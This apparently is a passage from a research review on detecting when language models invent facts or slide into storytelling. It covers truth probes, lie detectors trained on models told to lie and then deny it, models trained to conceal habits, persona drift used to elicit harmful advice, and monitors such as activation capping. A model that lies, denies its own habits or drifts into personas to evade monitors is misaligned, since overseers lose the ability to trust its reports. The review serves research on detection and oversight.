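When the team trained one probe on all the data together, it did well on every test, so a general direction exists. But under these labels, the probe should not flag a falsehood from someone who is pretending to be dishonest, while the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained should flag a falsehood from someone who is pretending to be a flat-earther. A developer could reasonably call either probe a lie detector, yet the two should give opposite readings in fiction.

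The model also doesn't necessarily use the general direction. Steering a smaller Llama model along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along directions for particular subjects mostly strengthened that preference.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied what changes inside a model when it is told to deceive. They asked models to judge statements as true or false under an honest, a neutral or a deceptive instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could still predict the model's answer from its activations under all three instructions.

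Long and colleagues take this to mean that the model keeps the facts and changes its answer at a late stage. The aliasing argument makes that less certain, because Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. When most answers are the reverse of the truth, a probe that predicts the answers looks much the same as one that detects the truth and reverses it.

Their other finding may be more useful for detecting slides. Sparse autoencoder features were similar under the honest and neutral instructions but shifted sharply under the deceptive one, mostly in the early and middle layers. Such a shift could in principle reveal a change of frame, even without showing which statements are true. But some of the shift may reflect the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt, and a model that slides into a story has received no such instruction.

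### Asking the model whether it lied

A detector can question the model after it makes a statement instead of reading the statement itself. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) used a fixed set of unrelated yes/no questions and found that the model's answers differed after a lie. It defined a lie as a false output from a model that demonstrably "knows" the truth.

A follow-up question may help partly by bringing the model back to the statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that a truth direction worked well on short chats that ended with a lie but poorly when more conversation followed the lie. Results improved greatly when they added a closing request to consider whether the chat contained truths or lies, and somewhat even when the request was an irrelevant one to count letters.

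Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on this kind of follow-up. They told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked it which country a city was in. Then they asked whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activations at the "yes" or "no". Because the model was sometimes told to deny its lies, the probe can't succeed just by detecting which answer the model gave.

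The probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on lies that a prompt had called for. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The team then trained a habit, such as making up academic citations, into each of 13 models that deny having it, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew about the habit. The probe's score fell to 0.65 on these models. The score for a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and the score for the method with unrelated questions fell to 0.50.

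A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the team had chosen examples in which that reasoning revealed the habit. The examples also involve deliberate concealment, whereas a model that invents a mayor's last evening in office may have nothing to conceal and might sincerely answer "no" if asked whether it lied.

A detector could also look for the part the model is playing. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that activations for honest and deceptive personas separate along one axis, with the default assistant near the honest ones. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. An existing probe scored 0.12 on these lies in Llama 3.3 70B, though a probe trained the same way on a deeper layer ranked them well. Directions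 based on personas could also do better than the existing probe, but mainly by responding to the wording of a denial. When a lie and an honest denial were the same sentence, the main persona directions did no better than random ones on two of the four models.

Al Zami and colleagues also tried to measure knowledge directly. They wrote the same denial of knowledge after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. They then compared the model's activations on the two sets. The resulting direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones on two models, and narrowly on a third.

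An invented motive is the opposite of such a lie, because the model asserts something it has no way of knowing. A direction for knowledge might therefore detect slides into storytelling better than one for deception. This knowledge direction needs more work first, because it may partly reflect the topics of the two sets of questions, which a text classifier could tell apart 95% of the time.

### Is a character's false line a lie?

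One objection to many of these tests is that an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying and, on Searle's account, isn't even asserting anything. Cooney and colleagues accept a version of this objection, noting that a role-play prompt may lead the model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case its statement isn't a lie by their definition. They therefore use their prompted lies mainly to compare detectors with one another.

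Applied to every case, the objection would leave nothing to detect. A model could deceive someone by switching to an ignorant character, even though, in a phrase Al Zami and colleagues quote, "no persona is ever lying". Von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against the default belief because users read the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for writing it.

Much of this dispute is about the word "lie", which a detector of slides into storytelling doesn't need. Whether a false sentence does harm depends on the frame, meaning whether the text is presented as fact or fiction, and a truth probe doesn't measure that. The probe is most useful if it reports whether a sentence agrees with the model's default belief, in fiction as elsewhere. A separate signal would have to identify the frame, and the right response would depend on both.

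| Sentence and setting | Default belief | Frame | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon landing was faked, in a story the user asked for | Contradicts it | Pretence | Nothing |
| The Moon landing was faked, in an answer about history | Contradicts it | Fact | An alarm |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, in an answer about Tolkien | Agrees, as a claim about the book | Fact | Nothing |
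| Varnholt told her deputy "I sold this town", in an answer about her resignation | There is none | Fact | A search for a source |

The persona tests don't cover typical slides into storytelling like the mayor's confession, because von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the assistant got wrong. A linear probe returns a number for any sentence, but nobody appears to have measured what that number means when the model has no default belief. The team used repeated questioning to establish default beliefs, and the same method could at least show when one is missing. If the assistant gives five different motives when asked five times why Varnholt resigned, it has no belief for a truth probe to recover.

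## Does a role or a story carry over into later answers?

Von Klinski and colleagues tested their personas one question at a time, but a conversation usually continues after a slide into storytelling. Suppose an assistant has invented a sentence in which Ilse Varnholt promises the harbour contract to a friend, and the user then asks whether anyone ever accused her of corruption. The invented sentence is now part of the text that the model continues. If the model answers "yes", it makes a second false claim, this time in prose that doesn't read like a story.

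Role-play leakage occurs when a model carries claims from a character it played, or content from a story, into later answers meant as fact. It can also cause detection errors, because the earlier text may change a truth probe's readings along with the model's answers.

### The same questions before and after a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues measured both effects, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They applied their factuality probe to general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and to topical questions about the subject of a particular conversation. A margin score compares its readings for the two possible answers:

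margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

The sum runs over the questions q, and φ is the probe's total before the sigmoid. If the true answer about sound scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe scores false answers higher than true ones.

The margin can be misleading when a model is playing a game. The team told Gemma that it was opposite day and gave it two reversed answers as examples, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the game required, and the margin turned negative. The probe, fitted only on ordinary questions, had probably learned which answer the situation called for rather than which one was true. The team therefore added opposite-day questions,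 labelled with the real-world truth, to the probe's training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues trained on forced wrong answers.

With this sturdier probe, the team replayed two conversations. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the team inserted the replies as if they were Gemma's own. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

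| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The probe's readings followed the same pattern. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topical questions turned negative after each conversation. Training on opposite-day questions did not prevent this.

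The chakra result is easier to interpret than the result for questions about the model's experience, where the right answers are open to dispute. There were probably few chakra questions, since 77.8% matches 14 correct answers out of 18, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance. Gemma also made more mistakes on a related subject, what kind of system it was, which is unsurprising after a conversation in which it had apparently called itself a god.

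The 95% figure could mislead anyone checking answers. A developer who tested the model mid-conversation with ordinary science questions would find almost nothing wrong, even though every answer about chakras was false.

The readings changed in a similar way whether Gemma wrote its side of the consciousness conversation or was given replies it hadn't written. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is playing whichever part the text gives it and hasn't lastingly changed its beliefs. The readings changed somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and very little in the 4-billion-parameter one.

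### A story has a much weaker effect

The most important comparison for slides into storytelling is with openly fictional text. Lampinen and colleagues built two conversations in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. The factuality readings barely moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness and shares the tested model's name, but still much less than after the other conversations.

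A slide has features of both cases. Its content is a story, but the assistant presents it in its own voice, as it did with the claims about chakras. If the missing label causes the reversal, an unlabeled invention about a mayor would carry over into later answers more than a short story about her would.

The experiment can't establish that the label is the cause, because the stories differed from the conversations in other ways. Each story was a single reply, while the conversations ran over several. The stories' narrators described events, while the model in the chakra conversation made claims in the first person and answered questions about them. With only two stories, the subject matter could also explain some of the difference. A direct test would show the model the same invented account of a real event twice, once as a story the user had requested and once as the assistant's own factual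 answer, then ask the same questions about the event each time.

### Characters from history

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* at first seems to contradict Lampinen's conclusion. Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play fifteen historical characters. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

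A system prompt made Llama adopt the character in every identity test but had much less effect on the truth probe. Scores fell for every kind of statement, by 0.91 for the character's false beliefs and 1.88 for the other falsehoods. This gave the character's beliefs a small advantage over comparable errors, but their scores stayed below the range of true statements.

The historical setting may have caused part of even this small shift. The team also showed 32 biographical questions and answers to Llama without naming the character. The gap between the two kinds of falsehood widened by 0.88 with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the other characters and 0.33 with neutral encyclopaedia-style facts.

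Training had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned models on 300 in-character answers or used a longer character-training procedure that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples (here, harmful medical advice) makes a model express harmful views on many other subjects.

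They rescaled the probe's output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The lift is how far false statements moved towards 1 after training. To test the models' behaviour, they had each model assert a false claim, then told it that many experts disagreed and recorded whether it defended the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The figures are for Llama.

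| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts don't all measure the same thing. The figure for character training is the change in the character's false beliefs minus the change in the other falsehoods, while the other two are direct changes. The character training figure also comes from an earlier layer than the one for emergent misalignment. At the later layer it is +0.201, which considerably narrows the difference between the two. The lift for emergent misalignment covers statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% for emergent misalignment covers 13 categories of claim.

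Even so, the first row differs from the other two. A model fine-tuned on in-character answers usually talks like Darwin but gives up Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended true statements from the period 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't giving way to every objection. The character-trained model defended the mistakes about as often as the emergently misaligned one did, but with a smaller change in the probe, so neither the probe nor the model's behaviour would have reliably predicted the other.

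### How far the two studies agree

Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own "Yes" or "No", while Sturgeon's team probed statements in the user's message. This difference probably isn't the main explanation. A model might represent a claim differently when someone else makes it, but the results didn't change significantly when Sturgeon's team repeated the scoring with the statements in the model's own reply.

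The choice of questions may matter more. Lampinen's reversals occurred on subjects the model had just discussed, while answers about general science were almost unaffected. Sturgeon's 120 statements per character covered a whole field and period, and a prompt that introduces Darwin doesn't include most of them. Both results would follow if leakage mainly affects claims already made in the conversation and closely related claims.

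*Not One Belief* (2026) gives this idea some support. Its researchers fitted a probe on a model's first answers to short factual questions, then froze the probe and tracked its reading through later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

Labelling could also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. A system prompt that reads "You are Charles Darwin" makes the pretence explicit, as a request for a story does, and nothing in the chakra conversation did this. However, Sturgeon's biographical facts, given without a name, didn't make the pretence explicit either, and they produced no reversal. Lampinen's scripted argument produced large swings even though its two sides were easy to recognise as roles.

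The probes also differ, and either could be tracking what the current speaker would say instead of what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues exposed this confound. Opposite-day training removes one version of it but doesn't train a probe to separate the truth from a character's sincere belief.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives further evidence that models treat labelled material differently. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in a marked section of the system prompt. When the unmodified Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact, its answer almost always mentioned where the fact came from. They also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's output more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact.

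They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, each document preceded by its own fact in the same marked section. After training, the model used the prompted fact without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions about facts it had never trained on, up from 9%. Words for falsity largely disappeared from the lens. As with Sturgeon's characters, a prompt mostly changed what the model said, while training also changed the internal reading. However, both readings used text written by the trained model, because the original model wouldn't assert the false facts as its own, and unnatural text might itself bring up words such as "wrong".

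### The Assistant Axis

A monitor could also track which character the model seems to be speaking as, instead of examining its claims. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that separates the usual assistant from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, from "reviewer" and "consultant" to "ghost" and "leviathan". Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model discarded responses that didn't express the role. The team averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get one vector per role, did the same for the ordinary assistant, and subtracted:

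v = μ_assistant − μ_roles

Here μ_roles is the average of the vectors for fully played roles. As a check, the team also looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the assistant's position. That direction was similar to v, and the assistant lay near one end of it. Characters in these models, whether human or machine, seem to vary mainly in how much they differ from the default assistant.

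Moving the activations away from the assistant end of the axis made models more likely to take on another identity. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Drift along this axis can therefore produce invented facts, at least about the speaker.

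The team tracked each conversation by averaging the activations over each reply and calculating how far the average lay along v. They had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away from it. In one of the philosophical discussions, Qwen told a user worried about losing touch with reality that they were "touching the edges of something real".

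The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A practical question can therefore bring the assistant back from a role. In one example, Qwen was playing an insider-trading broker, and a series of requests for ordinary explanations returned its readings to the normal range. It had complied with earlier harmful requests, but it then refused half the time when asked to help with a fake passport.

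A normal reading on this axis doesn't mean that earlier claims have stopped affecting later answers. A model could sound entirely like the assistant again and still repeat an invented accusation from earlier in the conversation. Nobody appears to have measured both the axis and the repetition of earlier claims in the same conversation.

### Holding the model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. At selected layers, for every token, it applies

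h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. Ordinary steering pushes on every token, but capping acts only when the model has moved too far.

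The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in its original role and assistant responses, and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that used a persona to get harmful advice, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same.

These tests provide little evidence about invented details. Capping might stop a model from speaking as a ghost or a broker but still let it make up a mayor's motive in the assistant's calm voice. In Lampinen's steering results, a direction that normally pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" had the opposite effect on questions about chakras after the chakra conversation. A developer would therefore need to test any such control late in long conversations as well as on short prompts.

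### Why persona drift is a different signal from storytelling

The writing conversations are the clearest sign that the axis doesn't measure storytelling. An assistant can help with a novel without becoming one of its characters, so a model may produce fiction while its position on the axis stays normal. The exceptions were requests for a particular authorial voice, such as one to make a piece "rougher, more ironic", which caused drift. A monitor on this axis would probably detect a slide into storytelling only if the model took on the narrator's voice strongly enough.

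*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the assistant, played characters and story characters in more detail, using sparse autoencoder features from three layers of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The model replied to emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story on request. The team kept features that occurred consistently, differed between settings and persisted when the prompt was reworded.

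The assistant shared 98 of these features with the played characters but only 12 with the stories. Features that produce the assistant's habits, such as offering help or validating the user's feelings, were often active during role-play and almost never in stories. A played character therefore seems to be a modified version of the assistant, while the assistant seems largely absent when the model describes a character in a story. This may be related to Lampinen's finding that stories carry over into later answers less than roles do, although Lampinen's team saw little carryover of any kind in this small Gemma model.

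Role-play and stories had some features in common. Danilov and colleagues say these features mark a state they call "Immersive Simulation Mode", and they describe two of the features in detail. The table shows the share of samples in which each of these two was active at least once.

| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
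| Continuing a story opening, with no request | 20.5% | 100% |

Feature 4360 mostly marks the start of a requested story, so it would be of little use for detecting an unrequested slide into storytelling. Feature 133 is more promising. It can activate without an instruction and stays active over stretches of a character's speech, so it might show roughly where a story begins.

It also appeared in some ordinary assistant replies, most often when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16.2%). The assistant sometimes added stage directions or adopted a theatrical tone, and suppressing the feature restored its usual style. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. In one conversation, a user began by despairing over kitchen tiles, and by the tenth turn Llama was describing how it held the user close and guided their hand to the putty knife. This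 is an unmarked slide into storytelling, though the invented events involve the speakers rather than a third person.

It is not known whether feature 133 responds to pretence or only to vivid prose. Strengthening it adds literary devices and depth of character, which suggests that it responds largely to how story-like the text is. If so, it would also respond to a truthful account of the night the *Titanic* sank. The samples were short and mostly emotional, and none was a factual answer that turned into fiction. The feature overlaps with persona drift, because strengthening it moved the model away from the assistant persona along an axis much like Lu's. A monitor that combined the feature with a measure of persona drift should not treat the two as independent evidence.

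### Ordinary context changes answers too

Conversations can change what a model says even when nobody is playing a role. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts. When models did their own research, none changed more than 10.8% of its answers. GPT-5 changed only 1.7%, so reading doesn't always change its answers much.

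The questions were mostly matters of opinion, where a good argument should be able to change an answer. The results show how much the earlier text matters, but not that models come to accept false claims. Choices of action also changed, sometimes more than the stated positions and sometimes less.

Earlier conversation often improves later answers. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers given with the whole conversation present against answers to the final message alone. An estimated 44.7% differed materially. The answer with the full conversation scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%. A detector that treated every effect of earlier text as leakage would therefore mostly flag answers that the earlier text had improved.

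Persona monitors have a similar problem with false alarms. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* tracked personality traits in Gemma 2 27B's activations over 2,940 simulated conversations. The model took on the user's style, and when the user had no assigned style, the topic alone explained 53–64% of the variation. An alarm threshold set on conversations about politics could easily be wrong for creative writing. A developer would need to set a baseline for each topic or look for sudden changes within one conversation.

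Conversation length also affects persona drift. Coding kept models close to the assistant persona in Lu's conversations of up to 15 turns, but *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in much longer coding sessions. The amount varied across 23 models from 10 organisations. Compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a session with a summary, didn't reliably reverse the drift, but a single anchoring message largely restored the assistant's usual manner.

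### Can a correction stop the leak?

Returning a model to a factual manner is easier than undoing the effect of its false claims. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them for spreading misleading ideas. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the truth but didn't become positive, so retracting false claims is evidently less effective than never making them. The margin for general questions also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

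Leaks also happen in the opposite direction, when a character uses information it couldn't have, and research on these points to a more dependable remedy. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested for them with 480 scenes, each paired with a twin in which only the hidden fact differed, so that lucky guesses could be subtracted. Across 11 open models, characters used the content of speech they couldn't hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely did this, but changing the scene's format raised the rate in two of them. Extra reasoning seldom helped, but giving the model only what the character could observe stopped the leak.

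For factual answers, the equivalent is to check each claim in a separate prompt, which the tests with invented cities also supported. The model can still write the answer in context, which often improves it. In the mayor example, a checker would receive only the claim that she had promised the contract to a friend, with enough detail to identify her and the contract. The checker would still need a source for anything the model never learned.

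## Can invented details be caught as they are written?

Checking each claim against a source is dependable but slow, and it can't start until the claim is complete. A faster detector would score each name, date or citation as the model writes it, based on how likely it is to have support. This score wouldn't depend on genre, so the detector could in principle flag an invented date in dry encyclopaedic prose, which a narrativity score would miss.

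In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe a detector for catching invented details as a model writes them. It scores entities instead of whole claims because an entity has clear boundaries in the text, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

### Labelling long answers

To train the detector, the team needed long answers with the invented details marked. They assembled more than 20,000 prompts about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark US court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which encourages a model to invent some.

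Claude 4 Sonnet then read each answer, picked out the entities and searched the web for evidence. It labelled every entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To count as supported, an entity had to be correct in its sentence as well as real, so a real senator credited with the wrong vote would fail.

The labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the team planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

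The labels are probably least reliable for little-known people. The team counted details labeled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a true detail about a small-town mayor would count as invented if the search didn't find it. Such people were also rare in the data, since the biography prompts were about notable people and the team chose famous court cases because models often declined to answer about obscure ones.

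### From token scores to an entity score

The detector is a linear probe that reads each token's activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and gives the token a score between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Suppose a model invents a name for the mayor's deputy, and the name's three tokens score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The name then scores 0.8, which is above an alarm threshold of 0.5, whereas the average of 0.43 would fall below it.

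Using the maximum token score makes sense because an error may affect only some of an entity's tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so training the probe to give "born" a high score would teach it to flag a correct word. Early in training, the probe learns from the label on every token. The emphasis then shifts to the maximum, so that a hallucinated entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token of a supported entity must score low.

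The team also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a model. The added weights make hallucinations easier to detect from the activations, but they can also change what the model writes. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions largely prevented this in Llama 3.1 8B, and the AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

### How well it works

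The main comparison is with entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy, which all measure the model's uncertainty. Tuomi also used entropy. Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling ten continuations, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely the meanings vary. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
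|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 |

The probes' training data did not include the medical questions. On the long factual answers, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones and the best uncertainty measure caught 39%. LoRA probes for three other models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89.

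Asking the model directly worked much worse. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68.

Probes also worked on text from other models, with AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A developer could therefore use an open model to check answers from a closed one, but would have to run a second model.

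The team also tried stopping an answer as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally answered about 76 in 100, 21 correctly and 55 incorrectly. With this rule, it answered 19, about half of them correctly. The rule removed more than 80% of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. The team considers this impractical for ordinary use.

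### What an entity detector misses

The example of the mayor contains little for this detector to score, because the labelling instructions list people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, but not motives or quotations. The accusation that Varnholt had promised the contract to a friend adds no name or date, and neither does the quotation "I sold this town".

The method can also catch errors that go beyond single entities. When Claude couldn't trace an error to one name or number, it sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as a claim that the US Senate never ratified something because of one senator's opposition. In an answer about a court case, both the labels and the probe marked "at his residence in San Diego", the kind of invented detail that a slide into storytelling produces. But most labelled spans are short, with a median of five tokens, and the team didn't report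 accuracy separately for invented scenes or motives.

The reported scores also cover only the entities that Claude had already located, and they don't count alarms the detector raises on the words between them. In practice, a detector has to find the entities itself.

### Later detectors

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used two probes to detect hallucinations in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One finds spans of text that make checkable claims, and the other estimates whether each span is hallucinated. Given the spans in held-out data, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. When the two probes ran together on new answers, 85% of the spans they flagged were hallucinated, but they caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

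When the system flags a claim, it asks the model in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. The team used further probes to reward good retractions and corrections during training. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 10 points came from the trained model inventing less in the first place, 13 from repairing the flagged claims, and 35 from inserting the repairs into the answer, which led the model to invent less in the text that followed.

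That effect could matter a great deal for slides into storytelling, because one invented sentence makes another more likely and an early retraction might stop the sequence. But the experiment used requests for dense factual answers, so it didn't test this on a story in progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so the evaluation could repeat mistakes in the training labels.

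More complex probes have brought smaller gains at low false-alarm rates, where gains matter most. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. The paper's accuracy figures match its AUROC figures to four decimal places, which suggests a reporting error.

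*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* tracks how activations change from layer to layer. Its AUROC fell by at most 2.4 points under a set of changes that included rewriting text in another register. A detector needs this stability to ignore genre. But its AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.755, and Marín reached 0.731 on the same benchmark from the text alone, though the set-ups differed.

A detector can also work token by token without using the activations of the model that wrote the text. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small models to mark errors in mathematical solutions. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, marked errors more accurately than a general reasoning model with 32 billion. A reader can find a mistake in algebra by checking the steps, but can't tell from the text alone whether a deputy's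 name is real.

### Detection without correction

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the direction that separates hallucinated from accurate answers, which a probe can find, can also be used to correct wrong answers. It corrected none of them in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, tested on 500 trivia questions. The researchers computed the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, then added a multiple of it at one layer just before the model began to answer. They tried three strengths in each direction, for a total of 42 combinations of model and strength.

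The test counted a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" as a failure, but that switch would be a success if the goal were to stop a slide into storytelling. A direction also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The experiment may have been faulty, because even random disturbance should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, yet the rate of such corrections stayed at exactly zero when the team sampled answers at random.

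Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length. Confidence did better in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. The AUROC for Pythia-6.9B was 0.761 for confidence and 0.660 for the best probe, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.752 and 0.671. The abstract gives a wider gap for Pythia than the results table does. The probes' one advantage was that they could warn before the first word. That warning was significantly stronger than a later one in only two models, and it wouldn't help with a slide that begins in the fourth sentence.

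Confidence doesn't seem to keep its advantage in larger models or on longer answers. Obeso and colleagues found a similar advantage on short trivia answers in Llama 3.1 8B, where entropy scored 0.938 and the linear probe 0.918. But the linear probe led by more than 0.10 on the same kind of question in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and by about 0.09 on long answers even in the smaller model. One likely reason for its lead on long answers is that a model writing a paragraph can be unsure of its wording as well as its facts, which makes raw uncertainty harder to interpret. Model size may not be the main cause of the difference between the studies, because Obeso's probes also learned from about 25,000 labelled answers and Roy's from a few hundred.

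The steering result is harder to extend to current frontier models, which could behave differently, because Roy's team tested only one method of intervention and no model above 7 billion parameters. In any case, the success of Prasad and colleagues suggests a safer design, in which the probe only flags a claim and the model then rewrites it.

### Summaries that depart from a source

Detection is easier when the model is supposed to stick to a supplied document, because the detector can compare the new text with the document without checking whether either is true. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate "observer" model. The observer processes the document followed by the new text, and a linear probe takes the observer's activations at the final full stop as input.

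With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as observer, the probe had F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two collections of news summaries. It scored 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, such as a bald man going for a haircut. With the 27-billion-parameter version as observer, it scored 0.84 on those stories. The 0.75 is a modest result, because flagging every story would score 0.67 if half of them contain a contradiction.

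The news scores are probably too high. The team asked a GPT-4.1 model to add an invented detail to make the false sentences, and used a different prompt for the accurate ones. The two prompts may have produced differences in wording like those Marín found in HaluEval. On that benchmark, *PARALLAX* (2026) found that a simple measure of word overlap between the hallucinated and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any model's activations. The contradictions are harder to detect because they reuse the story's vocabulary and spotting them requires some inference.

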